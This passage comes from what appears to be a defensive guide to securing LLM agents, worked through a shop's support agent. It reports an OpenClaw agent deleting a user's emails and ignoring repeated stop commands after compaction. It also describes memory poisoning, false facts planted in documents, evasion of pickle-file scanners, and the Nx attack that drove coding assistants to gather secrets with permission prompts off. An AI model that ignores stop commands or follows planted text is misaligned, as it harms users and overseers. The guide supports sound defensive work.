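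Some of the planted texts contained no instruction. One document on network administration described re-entering a password at an outside website as standard procedure for staying on the Wi-Fi. False facts like this entered memory in 8.3% of cases on OpenClaw and 64.5% on Hermes. Once stored, they influenced the later answer in 5.9% of cases on OpenClaw and 42.1% on Hermes. Multiplying the two rates gives an overall success rate of about 0.5% for OpenClaw and 27% for Hermes. These figures are only a rough guide to document stores, where the planted passage is already stored and the attacker only needs it to be retrieved.

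Scanning documents for attacks works less well against false facts than against commands. Dash and colleagues tested four prompt-injection defences on the same material. The best, PromptArmor, flagged 84% of the attacks with a recognisable pattern, such as an explicit command, but only 43% of those that looked like ordinary content. Adapting PromptArmor to memory attacks did not improve it.

As with training data, controlling who can write therefore matters more than scanning. In the shop, two named employees may publish articles, and the agent has read-only credentials. A second person reviews each addition and checks most carefully anything that would send money, passwords or customers to a new address. ANSSI recommends listing all external data sources and assessing how far to trust each one. The shop approves the delivery companies' official pages and excludes the forum.

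Each article expires after a year unless its owner renews it, which limits how long an unnoticed change can do harm and removes old policies. Staff keep earlier versions so they can undo a bad edit. Anything a customer writes goes into that customer's own partition, and a search on one customer's case cannot reach another customer's partition. A malicious customer can therefore tamper only with material used in their own cases.

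When a false passage gets through, staff need to find it. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend that agents show where the key parts of an answer came from and that logs record what information the agent retrieved. Staff can then trace a wrong reply to the passage behind it and find the other replies that used that passage.

### Memory needs permission to write

The shop's employees write its help articles, but the agent writes its own case notes, usually just after reading a stranger's email. Dash and colleagues describe four ways in which text gets into an agent's long-term memory. An input may contain an explicit instruction to remember something. The agent may have a standing instruction to save whatever seems relevant. The harness may summarise a long session and keep the summary. Some agents turn a finished task into a reusable procedure, which is particularly risky because the agent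 will follow the stored steps in later tasks.

Across all types of attack, malicious text entered memory in 34% of cases on OpenClaw, and 17% of the stored entries influenced a later session. On Hermes, the figures were 67% and 65%. Dash and colleagues attribute the gap to how the systems handle memory. Hermes saves information more freely and loads its memory into every new session, while OpenClaw looks in memory only when the agent calls a search tool. Both were tested only with GPT-OSS-120B, so the rates could differ with another model.

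*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) compared five memory systems over longer periods. The researchers built 155 sequences of tasks, such as handling email, travel bookings and bank payments. The agent began each task with a fresh context and whatever its memory system retrieved. The attacker could add text to only one tool result. In the main test, which used 93 of the sequences, the attacker added the text during the first task, and the researchers counted how often the agent did what the attacker wanted in at least one later task.

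That happened in 15% to 46% of runs, depending on the memory system. After another model refined the attacker's wording for each memory system, the range was 30% to 71%. The outcome also depended on whether the system retrieved what it had stored. One system, Graphiti, stored some form of the original poison in 98% of runs but retrieved it in only 33% of later tasks, because its searches return short statements of fact instead of the full records.

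Harmless material already in memory gave some protection in another test by Yang and colleagues, in which the agent first stored about 50 ordinary conversations. The poison then never affected a later task in the memory system Letta, but it still did so in 45% of runs with Memora, another memory system. The study did not test defences. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) describes defences against memory poisoning as an emerging area with little dedicated work.

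Dash and colleagues recommend placing controls where the agent writes to memory: narrow rules on what it may store, a record of each entry's origin, and checks on entries after they are stored. In practice, the model may propose an entry, but ordinary code decides whether to save it.

The shop's harness accepts notes only as a form. It takes the order number, date and refund amount from the shop's own systems, and the model chooses the type of problem from a fixed list, such as "damaged" or "late", so nobody can hide an instruction there. The form leaves out some useful details, such as a customer's request to leave parcels with a neighbour. For these, the shop allows one short free-text field, marks it as the customer's words and shows it only in that customer's cases. It deletes the note after 90 days.

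### What summaries lose

When a session approaches the limit of what the model can process, many harnesses use compaction, in which a model summarises the earlier part and the agent continues from the summary. The summary may keep the facts but omit a restriction or the record of who said what.

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, asked an OpenClaw agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and to do nothing until told. The agent tried to delete emails anyway and ignored repeated commands to stop, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026). Yue's own explanation was that the large inbox had triggered compaction and "it lost my original instruction" (quoted in Willison, 2026). She also wondered whether leftover instructions telling the agent to be proactive had contributed, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw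 AI agents the keys to her emails*.

**Lost sources.** *When Memory Becomes Authority* (Zhan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used 350 pairs of conversations to test whether memory preserves the source of a claim. In each pair, the user stated a fact, preference or decision in one conversation, while in the other the same claim came from a source without the user's authority, such as a document or the assistant's own suggestion. Seven methods of writing memory, each run with seven models, turned the conversations into notes. In 48 of the 49 combinations, some notes gave a claim more authority than its source had.

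Agents that received notes without sources could not tell whether the user had authorised an action. They took the action in 50.3% of cases where the user had not authorised it and 49.4% where the user had. Mentioning the source in the wording of the note reduced unauthorised actions only to 40.5%. Attaching a separate, correct label for the claim's authority reduced them to 5.8%, even when the wording left out the source.

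Zhan and colleagues then tested a complete system that assigned the labels automatically. Unauthorised actions fell from 59 of 350 cases to none, while the agent completed about 40% of authorised tasks with or without labels. The completion rate was low partly because some claims were never recorded in the notes, and labels cannot restore them.

Memory can also create false permissions without an attacker. In *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering*, Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol (2026) had one model keep a memory of changing permissions at a simulated company while a second model acted on that memory alone. In one case, a manager allowed an employee to buy lunches and coffee from a caterer for up to $6,000, then narrowed this to lunches. A later accounting record listed the caterer under "lunches and reception refreshments". The first model took this as permission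 to buy refreshments, and the second placed a $6,000 order for them.

The second model carried out an average of 0.8% of unauthorised requests when the first model wrote structured records from the whole history at once, and 27.7% when the first model updated the records step by step, as long-running agents usually do. The second model acted on false permissions in memory in 99% of trials. After the researchers corrected the memory, it did so in 1 trial of 390, so a more cautious agent would have been little help.

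The remedies had different drawbacks. Keeping only records whose cited sources all had the authority to grant permission cut unauthorised actions from 23.5% to 7.3%, but it also cut legitimate actions from 93.1% to 53.2%. Rebuilding the memory from the full history after every three batches of messages worked better, with 4.3% unauthorised and 96.0% legitimate actions, but used up to three times as much input text. Its benefit can also fade quickly, as in a small test where unauthorised actions reached 48.1% when two ordinary updates followed the last rebuild. The cases were synthetic, but they show why a company should keep permissions in a database and not in an agent's notes.

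**Summaries inserted as user messages.** Some security software uses the user's request to decide what an agent may do. Progent, for example, has a model read the latest user message and write a list of permitted tool calls, including limits on details such as the payee. Ordinary code then blocks every other call. Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, found that compaction can undermine this protection. In all 1,108 automatic compactions they recorded in two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, the harness inserted the summary as a user message, so a program like Progent would read it as the user's own request.

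In one experiment, a user gave an agent the landlord's account number and asked about a notice. The notice, written by an attacker, listed a different account as a plain fact. After the conversation was compacted into a summary, the user asked the agent to pay the month's rent. Permissions derived from the summary allowed payment to the attacker's account in 91% of cases when one model wrote them and 59% when another did. Permissions derived from the user's messages never allowed it. An agent acting on the summary's permissions paid the attacker in 33 of 80 sessions.

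Progent normally sets its permissions once, at the start of a session. Fei and colleagues had it set new ones for each request, because the agent completed 41 of 60 second tasks that way and only 7 otherwise. The result therefore applies to a modified Progent, which is closer to what a long-running agent needs.

A better summariser would not solve the problem. Newer models flagged the attacker's text in 219 of 220 summaries when it was an instruction, but rarely when it was an account number presented as a fact. Fei and colleagues proved a limit that explains why. Let p<sub>L</sub> be the probability that a system allows a payment to an account in a legitimate record, and p<sub>A</sub> the probability that it allows one to an account in an attacker's record. If the system sees only the text and not who wrote it, then

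p<sub>L</sub> − p<sub>A</sub> ≤ TV(P<sub>L</sub>, P<sub>A</sub>).

P<sub>L</sub> and P<sub>A</sub> are the probability distributions of the text the system reads in the two cases. The total variation distance TV measures how well anyone could tell them apart, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). If the attacker imitates a legitimate record exactly, TV is 0 and the system must accept the imitation as often as the real record. The same reasoning helps explain why detectors miss false facts in documents.

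Fei and colleagues give the agent the summary but give the permission software only the user's own messages, each with a cryptographic code that the harness attached on arrival. If a message is missing, altered or out of order, the software permits nothing. In 40 test sessions under attack, no attacker's action succeeded while the agent worked from a summary. The agent completed 19 of the 40 user tasks when the summary was presented as a tool result, compared with 27 without compaction.

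These results come from replayed test sessions, not a live product. The method also protects only what the user states, so if the user asks the agent to pay whichever account the notice gives, the attacker still chooses the account. Codex's developers made a simpler change in October 2026, and the component that reviews Codex's actions now treats summaries as the assistant's words instead of the user's.

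The shop avoids compaction by starting a new session for each email. The harness inserts the full standing instructions every time. It also reads the customer's verified identity and record of refunds already paid from a database that the model cannot edit.

### Secrets and logs

Anything in the context may end up in a reply or a tool call, so passwords and API keys do not belong there. This includes the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions at the start of the context, because a prompt injection may override an instruction to keep a key secret. In the shop, the model's refund request contains an order number and an amount, and the harness adds the payment service's key when it runs the call. The fraud team's thresholds could leak in the same way, so they also stay out of the system prompt.

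ASD's ACSC and its partners warn that agent systems attract attackers because they gather prompts, company documents and API keys in one place. Logs can gather the same kind of material. ANSSI recommends logging enough to reconstruct an incident: users' queries, the processing applied to them before they reach the model, tool calls, retrieved data, the actions of output filters and the replies. The query and the text sent to the model need separate records because they often differ.

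The shop's harness removes card numbers, passwords and login codes before writing a log entry, and replaces names and addresses with a customer number. It leaves the rest of each email intact, since investigators may need an attacker's exact words. It saves each help article once and refers to it by a hash instead of repeating it for every case, which keeps the logs much smaller. The agent cannot write to the logs directly, and a person must approve any request to delete them, as ASD's ACSC and its partners advise.

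ANSSI sets no retention period and refers organisations to data protection law. A sensible period depends on how long an attack might stay hidden. The shop's case notes last 90 days, so it keeps full logs for 120 days to let staff examine the email behind a harmful note. After that it keeps only a list of actions, amounts and document hashes, for a year. If a customer asks the shop to erase their data, staff must also search the notes, the logs and the vector database, since software can sometimes reconstruct text from its vectors.

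## Choosing a model and verifying its components

The shop's engineers wrote only a small part of the software their agent depends on. The model, the program that reads incoming email and the client for the payment service all come from other organisations. A flaw or a deliberate change in any of them can defeat even careful controls on documents and memory. ETSI therefore requires developers and operators to assess the AI-specific risks of every external component they use, and to investigate any outside provider they work with.

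### When the safest design has no LLM

Under ETSI's standard, an organisation deciding whether to create an AI system must first document the problem it wants to solve, the security risks and its plans for dealing with them. For repetitive tasks, ASD's ACSC and its partners advise considering every kind of solution, including dropping a low-value process, because the alternatives may carry less risk than an agent.

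Much of the shop's email doesn't need a language model. Customers can log in and track their parcels on the order page. A request to refund a cracked kettle fits a web form with an order number, a reason chosen from a list and space for a photo. Ordinary code can check that the customer bought the kettle within the last 30 days for less than $50, then issue the refund. The form's contents never go to a model, so prompt injection can't happen there, although a customer can still lie about the damage.

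An LLM is more useful for a rambling complaint about two orders and a missed delivery, which no form is designed to handle. The shop therefore offers the form first and keeps the agent for customers who still write a message.

### What each kind of model exposes

A hosted model runs on its provider's computers, and customers reach it over an API. With an open-weight model, anyone can download, modify and run the weights. Buyers also choose between general and narrow models, and between text-only models and multimodal ones, which also accept images or sound.

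| Choice | What it exposes | Who can fix a flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | Every context goes to the provider, which can also change or withdraw the model | The provider, for all customers at once |
| Downloaded weights | The operator's own servers, through the software that loads and runs the files | The operator, who must install any new version |
| General model | Abilities the task doesn't need, such as writing code, which an attacker may put to use | Usually its developer; operators can limit the tools around it |
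| Narrow model | Fewer abilities: a classifier with six possible labels cannot write an email | Often the operator, who can afford to retrain a small model |
| Text-only model | Malicious text | Whoever maintains the model |
| Multimodal model | Malicious text, instructions inside images or sound, and flaws in the software that decodes them | Whoever maintains the model and the decoding software; operators can block unused inputs |

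Provision 5.1.3-1.2 of ETSI's standard requires developers to manage the security risks of models with functions the system doesn't need, where more functions mean more risk. Its example is a multimodal model in a system that needs only one type of input. Because the requirement is to "manage" the risks, a developer may keep such a model and close off the unused parts.

The shop has to do that because the hosted model that handles its emails best also accepts images. A photo of a broken kettle could contain a handwritten instruction to approve a larger refund, and a filter that reads only the email's text would miss it. The harness therefore saves photos for staff and indicates to the model only whether the customer attached one. This means the agent can't judge the damage itself, which the shop accepts because refunds are capped at $50. Staff also check a sample of the photos.

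### Testing a released model again

Provision 5.2.3-3 requires developers and operators to re-run evaluations on any released model they intend to use. A developer's published scores come from testing its own version of the model with its own instructions and test cases. The shop has fine-tuned the model and uses different instructions and tools.

Downloaded weights also need checking because someone may have altered them. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), a US congressional report found that an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu originally refused about 95% of harmful requests. A modification estimated to cost $4,400 reduced the refusal rate to between 3% and 6%, so a safety score for the original would be badly misleading about the modified copy.

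The shop needs at least two measurements for each candidate. The attack success rate is the share of test attacks that achieve the attacker's goal, and utility is the share of legitimate test tasks that the system completes. A model that refuses every email would have an attack success rate of zero but would complete none of the legitimate email tasks.

The number of tests matters too. If the true attack success rate were 1%, the chance that 300 independent attacks all fail would be 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 5%. So 300 failed attacks support a claim that the rate is below about 1%, while 30 support only a claim that it is below about 10%. Both claims cover only attacks like those tested, and testing would miss a backdoor whose trigger nobody tried.

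ETSI allows operators to choose a poorly documented model, but they must justify the decision in writing (there may have been no other supplier, for example), assess the risks, put mitigating controls in place and share the documentation with end-users.

### The dispute over downloadable weights

Companies' use of downloaded weights became a political issue in the United States in 2026, mainly because so many of the best open-weight models are Chinese. On 20 November John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, the Republican chairs of two House committees, published the results of an investigation they had begun in April. In the foreword to the full report (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026), they compared Chinese models to network equipment from Huawei. American carriers bought that equipment because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to replace it.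 They argued that models are harder to trace than equipment, because a company can download one, adapt it, rename it and pass it on inside another product without disclosing its origin.

One of their cases, Airbnb, closely resembles the shop. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States, and one of these models powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. The delivery company DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families on which it spent at least $5,000 each. It estimated that replacing one of them, which was embedded in a larger system, could take six months, but said it could switch away from most of the others almost immediately.

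The chairs' evidence includes breaches at South Korean banks in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool powered by an open-weight DeepSeek model. A company would not protect itself from such attacks by renting a different model for its own customer support.

The more relevant argument for a buyer is that nobody outside the developer knows how the model was trained. Bot Mutiny reported that the chairs cited independent researchers' finding that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned politically sensitive topics. In September the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) had also accused six Chinese developers of collecting billions of tokens of output from American models to train their own. The accusation is mainly about theft, but training on another model's output would also make provenance harder to establish. Draganov and colleagues found that a bias can pass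 from one model to another through ordinary-looking answers, so a model trained this way may acquire faults that its developer doesn't know about.

According to IANS, the chairs conceded that running the models on American servers substantially reduces the risk of sending user data directly to China. They still want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and high-risk operations in critical infrastructure. Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that none of the three companies in the investigation immediately responded to a request for comment. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, supported the report and told Smalley that companies will always put a lower initial cost ahead of security.

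Critics had objected before the report came out. In August, *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quoted industry experts who called the inquiry politically driven and said it would raise costs for American companies and consumers. In *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake*, Lambert and Xu (2026) defended open-source AI more fully in June, arguing that openness makes models safer because more engineers can find faults and train out unwanted behaviour such as censorship, and that a model on a company's own servers sends no data to its developer.

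The argument that openness helps people find faults is weaker for model weights than for ordinary software. A programmer can read source code and see what it does, but nobody can read billions of numbers that way. Outsiders can still run as many tests as they like on downloaded weights and study the model's internal activity, which a hosted model's customers usually can't do. Hosted models also have undisclosed training data, so renting one doesn't remove that risk.

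A stronger reason to download a model is independence. A week before Lambert and Xu wrote, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's most advanced models. A hosted model can thus become unavailable for reasons unrelated to the customer, whereas a company that has downloaded the weights can keep running them.

The same permanence makes flaws harder to fix. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) points out that developers lose control of weights once they publish them. If researchers find a flaw, the developer may release a better version, but every operator has to notice, test and install it. ETSI requires developers to have contingency plans for when they can't provide updates. For an operator with downloaded weights, such a plan could be a second, already tested model that can take over.

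The chairs also want the United States to build competitive open-weight models of its own, IANS reported. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) had urged the US government in September to make safer open-weight models a national priority. Such models would give buyers more choice, but buyers would still need to check the origin and behaviour of any model they downloaded.

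When a company chooses a model, the model's country of origin matters less than whether the company has the staff to test the model, patch the software around it and replace it. The shop has five engineers, none of whom has run a large model, so it keeps renting its LLM. It does download one small open-weight model, a classifier that sorts incoming email into queues such as "damaged" and "late". The classifier can't call tools, so a wrong label only sends an email to the wrong queue.

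### Model files that run code

The classifier comes as a set of files, and opening some types of model file can give an attacker control of the computer, regardless of the weights inside.

For years, the usual way to save a model in PyTorch, the most widely used software for building neural networks, relied on a Python format called pickle. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved objects, and these can call any function that Python is able to import, using values from the file. This flexibility lets pickle save almost anything, but it also lets an attacker create a file that runs an operating-system command to download malware. The command runs while the file is loading, with all the access of the program that opened it.

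Scanners look for dangerous function names in pickle files, but attackers can evade the scanners. In February 2025 the security company ReversingLabs described two malicious models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. The attackers had compressed the files in an unusual way and deliberately broken the pickle data partway through. Hugging Face's scanner didn't flag them. Python runs pickle instructions in order, so the malicious ones at the start ran before the loader reached the broken part and reported an error. Hugging Face removed the models within a day of hearing from ReversingLabs.

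Weight-only formats avoid the problem by leaving out instructions, so a file has no way to make the loader call a function. A safetensors file, for example, has three parts: eight bytes that give the length of the header, the header itself, and the weights. The header lists each block of weights with its name, number type, dimensions and position in the file. A block of 4,096 × 4,096 two-byte numbers must occupy exactly 33,554,432 bytes, so the loader can reject a header that gives a different size.

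PyTorch has a restricted mode for opening pickle files that permits only a short list of functions. It became the default in version 2.6, released in January 2025. A few months later, PyTorch's developers disclosed that a crafted file could run code even in the restricted mode of earlier versions. A file format that cannot contain executable instructions is safer, although its loader could still have bugs.

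A safer weight format does not protect against other code in the download. Some models come with Python files that the loading software will run if an engineer turns on an option to trust them. Others include a chat template, a small program that arranges messages into the context, and an attacker who edits it can insert instructions into every conversation. The shop accepts weights only as safetensors files, leaves the trust option off and reads the template. If a model it needed existed only as a pickle file, the engineers would have to open the file to convert it, so they would do this in a sandbox, an environment that limits which files, networks and processes a program can reach.

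### Signing and verifying a model

The shop can't tell from a safe format whether it has the right file. ETSI requires developers to publish cryptographic hashes for model components they release to others. But an attacker who takes over a download page can replace both the file and the hash beside it.

A digital signature closes that gap. The publisher signs the model with a secret private key and distributes a matching public key that anyone can use to check the signature. Only the private key can produce a valid signature. Signing and verifying a model usually goes as follows.

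1. The publisher computes a hash of every file in the release, including the settings and chat template as well as the weights, and lists the hashes in a manifest.
2. The publisher signs the manifest with the private key.
3. The shop checks the signature with the public key. It then checks that the key belongs to the publisher it expected, because an attacker can make a perfectly valid signature with a key of their own.
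4. The shop recomputes each file's hash and rejects the release if any hash differs, or if a file is missing or not on the list.
5. The server repeats the check each time it loads the model, because someone could have altered the files since the download.

Step 3 depends on a trustworthy link between a key and a name. In April 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body, released version 1.0 of a model-signing tool that can use a service called Sigstore to provide this link. The signer logs in with an existing account, and Sigstore issues a certificate, valid for a few minutes, that links the account to a key. It also records the signing in a public log, where a publisher can notice signatures it didn't make. The shop must still specify which account it expects to have signed the model.

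Engineers are tempted to skip step 5 because large models take time to hash. At one gigabyte per second, a 140-gigabyte model takes 140 seconds. The shop's classifier is under one gigabyte, so the check hardly delays a restart. The server then loads the files from read-only storage, so no one can swap them between the check and loading.

A valid signature proves that whoever controlled the key signed exactly these files, but not that the model is safe, that its training data was clean or that the signer trained it. A publisher can sign a backdoored model without knowing about the backdoor, and anyone who steals the key can sign anything. An old version with a known flaw also still has a valid signature, so the shop has to check the version number separately.

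The shop can't use signatures to verify its main LLM, because it never receives the model files. It can verify that it has connected to the model company's API, but it has to trust the company's statement about which weights produced the answer.

### Bills of materials

When someone discloses a flaw in a component, every company that uses the component needs to find out quickly. Many don't know they use it, because it came inside something else they installed. A software bill of materials is a machine-readable list of the components in a product, with each one's supplier, version and dependencies. An AI bill of materials adds the models and datasets, including the base model for each fine-tuned model.

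Two entries from the shop's list might look like this, with invented names.

| Field | Software package | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Name and version | examplemail 4.2.1 | email-sorter 1.3 |
| Supplier | Examplemail project | Example Labs |
| Hash of the files | 9f2c… | 51be… |
| Depends on or derives from | textdecode 2.0.4 | Base model S-Small 2.1 |
| Training data | None | Public support tickets, version 3 |
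| Where the shop uses it | Mail collector | Mail sorting |

Suppose the maintainers of textdecode announce that a specially written email can make versions 2.0.0 to 2.0.5 run an attacker's code. No one at the shop chose textdecode, which came with examplemail. An engineer searches the list and finds version 2.0.4 in the mail collector. The fix is urgent because the collector opens every email that strangers send. The engineer stops the collector, installs the corrected version and searches the logs for suspicious emails that arrived before the fix. If textdecode had appeared only in a program for printing shipping labels, the fix would have been less urgent.

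The model entry works the same way. If researchers find a backdoor in S-Small 2.1, the shop can see that its classifier is built on that model, provided Example Labs disclosed it. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its flagship Composer 2 model on one from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, and the House chairs' report said this became public only after an independent developer identified it, according to IANS. The chairs proposed an AI bill of materials partly to help buyers trace models in such cases.

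ETSI requires developers, operators and data custodians to keep an inventory of their assets and how they connect. ASD's ACSC and its partners refer organisations buying agents to CISA's guidance on software bills of materials. The shop generates a new bill of materials automatically with every release, because an outdated one can give false reassurance. Even a current one helps only after someone has discovered a flaw in a component. For the hosted LLM, the bill of materials contains little more than the provider's name and the model's version.

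### Tools, plugins and packages

Agents add to the ordinary risks of third-party software because some choose or install components while they work. ASD's ACSC and its partners warn about squatting, in which an attacker publishes a malicious tool or agent under a legitimate name or a similar one. An engineer who wants "examplemail" might install "example-mail" by mistake. Coding assistants also sometimes invent plausible package names, which an attacker can then register. Models choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often, so a tool's description can mislead them too. The agencies recommend plain descriptions in a standard format.

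They also recommend that the organisation keep a list of approved tools and versions and check it regularly. The list should specify versions because a harmless component can become malicious in a later release. Pinning a version means recording the exact release, preferably with its hash, so that the installer rejects any other.

Checking package names wouldn't have prevented the compromise of Nx, a software build tool that developers download millions of times a week. On 26 August 2025, attackers used a stolen publishing credential to release malicious versions under its real name on npm, the main public store of JavaScript packages. These versions searched each computer for passwords, keys and cryptocurrency wallets. If they found an AI coding assistant, they prompted it to help with the search, with its permission requests turned off. They then uploaded the results to public repositories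 under the victims' own GitHub accounts.

A user reported the problem after about two hours, and npm removed the malicious versions about two hours later. The security company GitGuardian later counted 2,349 distinct secrets in the exposed data. Pinning protected many projects, but some developers who used it were still unprotected because an extension for a popular code editor automatically fetched the latest version of Nx when they opened a project.

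The shop pins every package by version and hash, and its live servers can't install anything new. It waits seven days before adopting a routine release, which would have been ample time for others to discover the Nx attack. It adopts fixes for known security flaws without the wait, since a delay would leave it open to attacks that are already public. The agent can use only the tools on the shop's approved list and has no tool for finding or installing others. The shop's engineers wrote the descriptions of the approved tools themselves.

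## Separating untrusted text from the power to act

Checking its tools and packages makes it more likely that the shop's agent runs software that does what its developers intended, but a stranger's email can still influence how the agent uses that software. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) proposes that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger any consequential action, meaning one that could harm the system or its surroundings. Examples include paying a refund and sending a reply that contains a link with private data in its address.

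Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that a general-purpose agent can offer reliable guarantees while it depends on today's kind of language model. They therefore describe six design patterns for agents with narrower jobs, each of which restricts what the agent can do, and apply them to ten examples, from a file-search assistant to a medical chatbot.

### Choosing actions before reading

The simplest pattern is the action selector. Developers write a list of permitted actions, and the model selects one for each request, perhaps filling a blank in a prepared database query. Ordinary code runs the action and sends the result straight to the user. The result is never returned to the model, so text planted in a database record or web page can't influence it. The request itself can still influence the model, but only by changing which item it selects from the list, so every item must be safe for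 anyone who can send a request to trigger.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of a support chatbot that can send customers a link to their last order or direct them to the page for changing a password. It is little more than a menu that accepts ordinary language, so it can't help with any request its developers didn't foresee.

Plan-then-execute lets the model make more of the decisions. Before it sees any outside data, the model reads the user's request and writes a fixed list of tool calls, which the harness runs in order. The model can use the results to fill in later calls, but the harness blocks any call that is not in the plan.

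Suppose an office worker asks an assistant to send today's schedule to a manager, John Doe. The plan has two calls, one to read today's calendar and one to email John. Anyone who can send the worker a calendar invitation can plant text that the model reads during the first call. That text can't add a third call, and it can't redirect the email, because the plan already contains John's address. But the model writes the body of the email after reading the calendar, so the planted text can change the body completely. John might receive a message from a trusted colleague asking him to approve a payment.

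Security engineers call this control-flow integrity. It protects the sequence of operations but not the data that passes through them. The permitted operations can also be dangerous by themselves. A file assistant whose plan allows only searching for files and moving them could still move confidential files to a public network drive. A plan also doesn't help when the attacker writes the request. The shop's agent takes its requests from strangers' emails, so an attacker could determine the plan by sending a malicious email.

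Code-then-execute replaces the list with a short program, which can contain loops and conditions and can call a second LLM, without tools, to process untrusted text. If the office worker asks the assistant to tell all regular collaborators about a holiday, the number of emails is unknown until the assistant has searched the calendar, but a program can loop over however many names it finds. Software can also follow each value through the program and label data by its source. The body of the email to John is still no safer than before. If the program chooses between branches based on something it reads, an attacker may also be able to choose the branch, as *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2026) points out.

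Planning ahead makes an agent less flexible, because the model must choose its actions before it sees the data. One of the ten examples is an agent that answers questions from a company's databases. If generated code analyses the query results and no LLM reads them, text planted in a database can't reach a model. But then the agent can't judge whether the results answer the question, or try a better query if they don't.

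### Reading without tools

A model can also read untrusted text freely if it has no tools to misuse. The map-reduce pattern, named after a method for dividing large computations among many computers, gives each document its own LLM. For example, an agent that has to find this month's invoices in a folder and email them to the accounts department would use a separate LLM to read each file.

1. The harness gives each file to a separate LLM that has no tools.
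2. Each LLM answers yes or no to the question of whether its file is one of this month's invoices. The harness rejects any other output.
3. Ordinary code, or another LLM that sees only these answers, collects the matching files and sends them.

An attacker can get a malicious file sent to the accounts department, but a convincing invoice would have the same result. The file cannot change the recipient or affect what happens to other files. Map-reduce suits work that divides into independent pieces with short answers. It needs an LLM call for every piece, and no call includes two files, so it would not detect two invoices charging for the same goods.

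Map-reduce is a special case of the dual LLM pattern, which Simon Willison proposed in 2023. A privileged LLM plans and calls tools but never sees untrusted text. A quarantined LLM reads the untrusted text but has no tools. An orchestrator, which is ordinary software, sits between them. If a user asks the agent to send a message to the contact address in a document, the work proceeds as follows.

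1. The privileged LLM asks for the address in the document.
2. The orchestrator gives the document to the quarantined LLM, which returns an address.
3. The orchestrator stores the address under a name such as $VAR1 and gives the privileged LLM only the name.
4. The privileged LLM calls the email tool with $VAR1 as the recipient.
5. The orchestrator replaces $VAR1 with the stored address and runs the call.

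An instruction hidden in the document never reaches the model that has the tools. However, the attacker can still control what $VAR1 contains, and therefore where the message goes. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also warn about using a quarantined model to draft replies. If the model can read private emails, a hidden instruction can make it encode them in the draft as invisible characters, which neither the privileged model nor the user would notice. A quarantined model should therefore receive as little private data as possible.

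When the privileged model needs to know what the text contained, the orchestrator can pass it values in a strict format, such as a number or a category from a fixed list. In the design for a coding agent, the quarantined model converts outside documentation into a formal description of functions, with names of at most 30 characters. This conversion will probably remove any injection, but it also removes the explanations and examples that make documentation useful.

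Context minimisation deals with attacks in the user's own request. Suppose someone asks a car dealer's chatbot for a price and adds an instruction to offer a huge discount. The model first turns the request into a database query for current offers. The harness then deletes the request from the context, and the model writes its answer using only the query results.

The protection depends on what remains in the model's context. In the design for a medical chatbot, the model summarises a patient's symptoms, and a doctor or a database supplies a diagnosis for the model to explain. If the patient's message is deleted but a free-text summary remains, an injection can still pass through the summary. A summary in fixed fields prevents this. With either kind of summary, the model's answer can't cover details that the summary left out.

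### The support agent redesigned

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend combining patterns, since no single one is likely to stop every threat. To see the drawbacks of each pattern in practice, the shop's engineers first sketch two versions of the support agent, each built mainly on one pattern. In both versions, ordinary code supplies the customer's verified identity, applies the web form's checks to every refund and blocks a second refund for the same order.

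The first version uses the action selector. The model reads the email and picks from a list: send the returns policy, send a link to the tracking page, refund a damaged item, or pass the message to staff. For a refund it also copies the order number. Staff wrote every reply in advance.

The other version uses two LLMs. The quarantined model, which has no tools or account data, reads the email and fills in a form with up to three order numbers. For each order, it picks a problem and a requested remedy from fixed lists. The harness rejects anything that doesn't fit the form. The privileged model receives the form, the refund policy and the parts of the customer's account that the shop's own systems wrote. It doesn't receive delivery instructions or free-text notes, because customers wrote those. It then requests refunds and drafts a reply, which the harness can send only to the verified customer.

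| Case | One model with every tool | Action selector | Dual LLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cracked kettle, $30 refund | Pays and writes a personal reply | Pays and sends a standard reply | Pays and writes a reply based on the form |
| Two orders and a missed delivery in one message | Handles all three problems | Passes the message to staff | Handles the problems that fit the form |
| A parcel that must arrive before a birthday | Can mention the date in its reply | Passes the message to staff | Loses the date unless the form has a field for it |
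| Hidden request for another customer's address | May send the address | Has no such action | Keeps the request away from the model that sees accounts |
| False claim of damage | May pay | May pay | May pay |
| LLM calls for each email | Several | One | At least two |

The dual LLM version also solves the problem with the rule that an LLM's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote its input, because a model with no privileges reads the stranger's email and the model that can request a refund never does.

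The shop chooses this version because its web form already handles requests that fit a short list, and customers who email usually have problems that don't. If the quarantined model marks a message as "other", a member of staff answers it. The form that the model fills in is now the weak point, because an instruction hidden in an email can put any permitted value in any field. The engineers therefore design the refund checks as if a hostile sender had filled in the form.

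### Two quick checks

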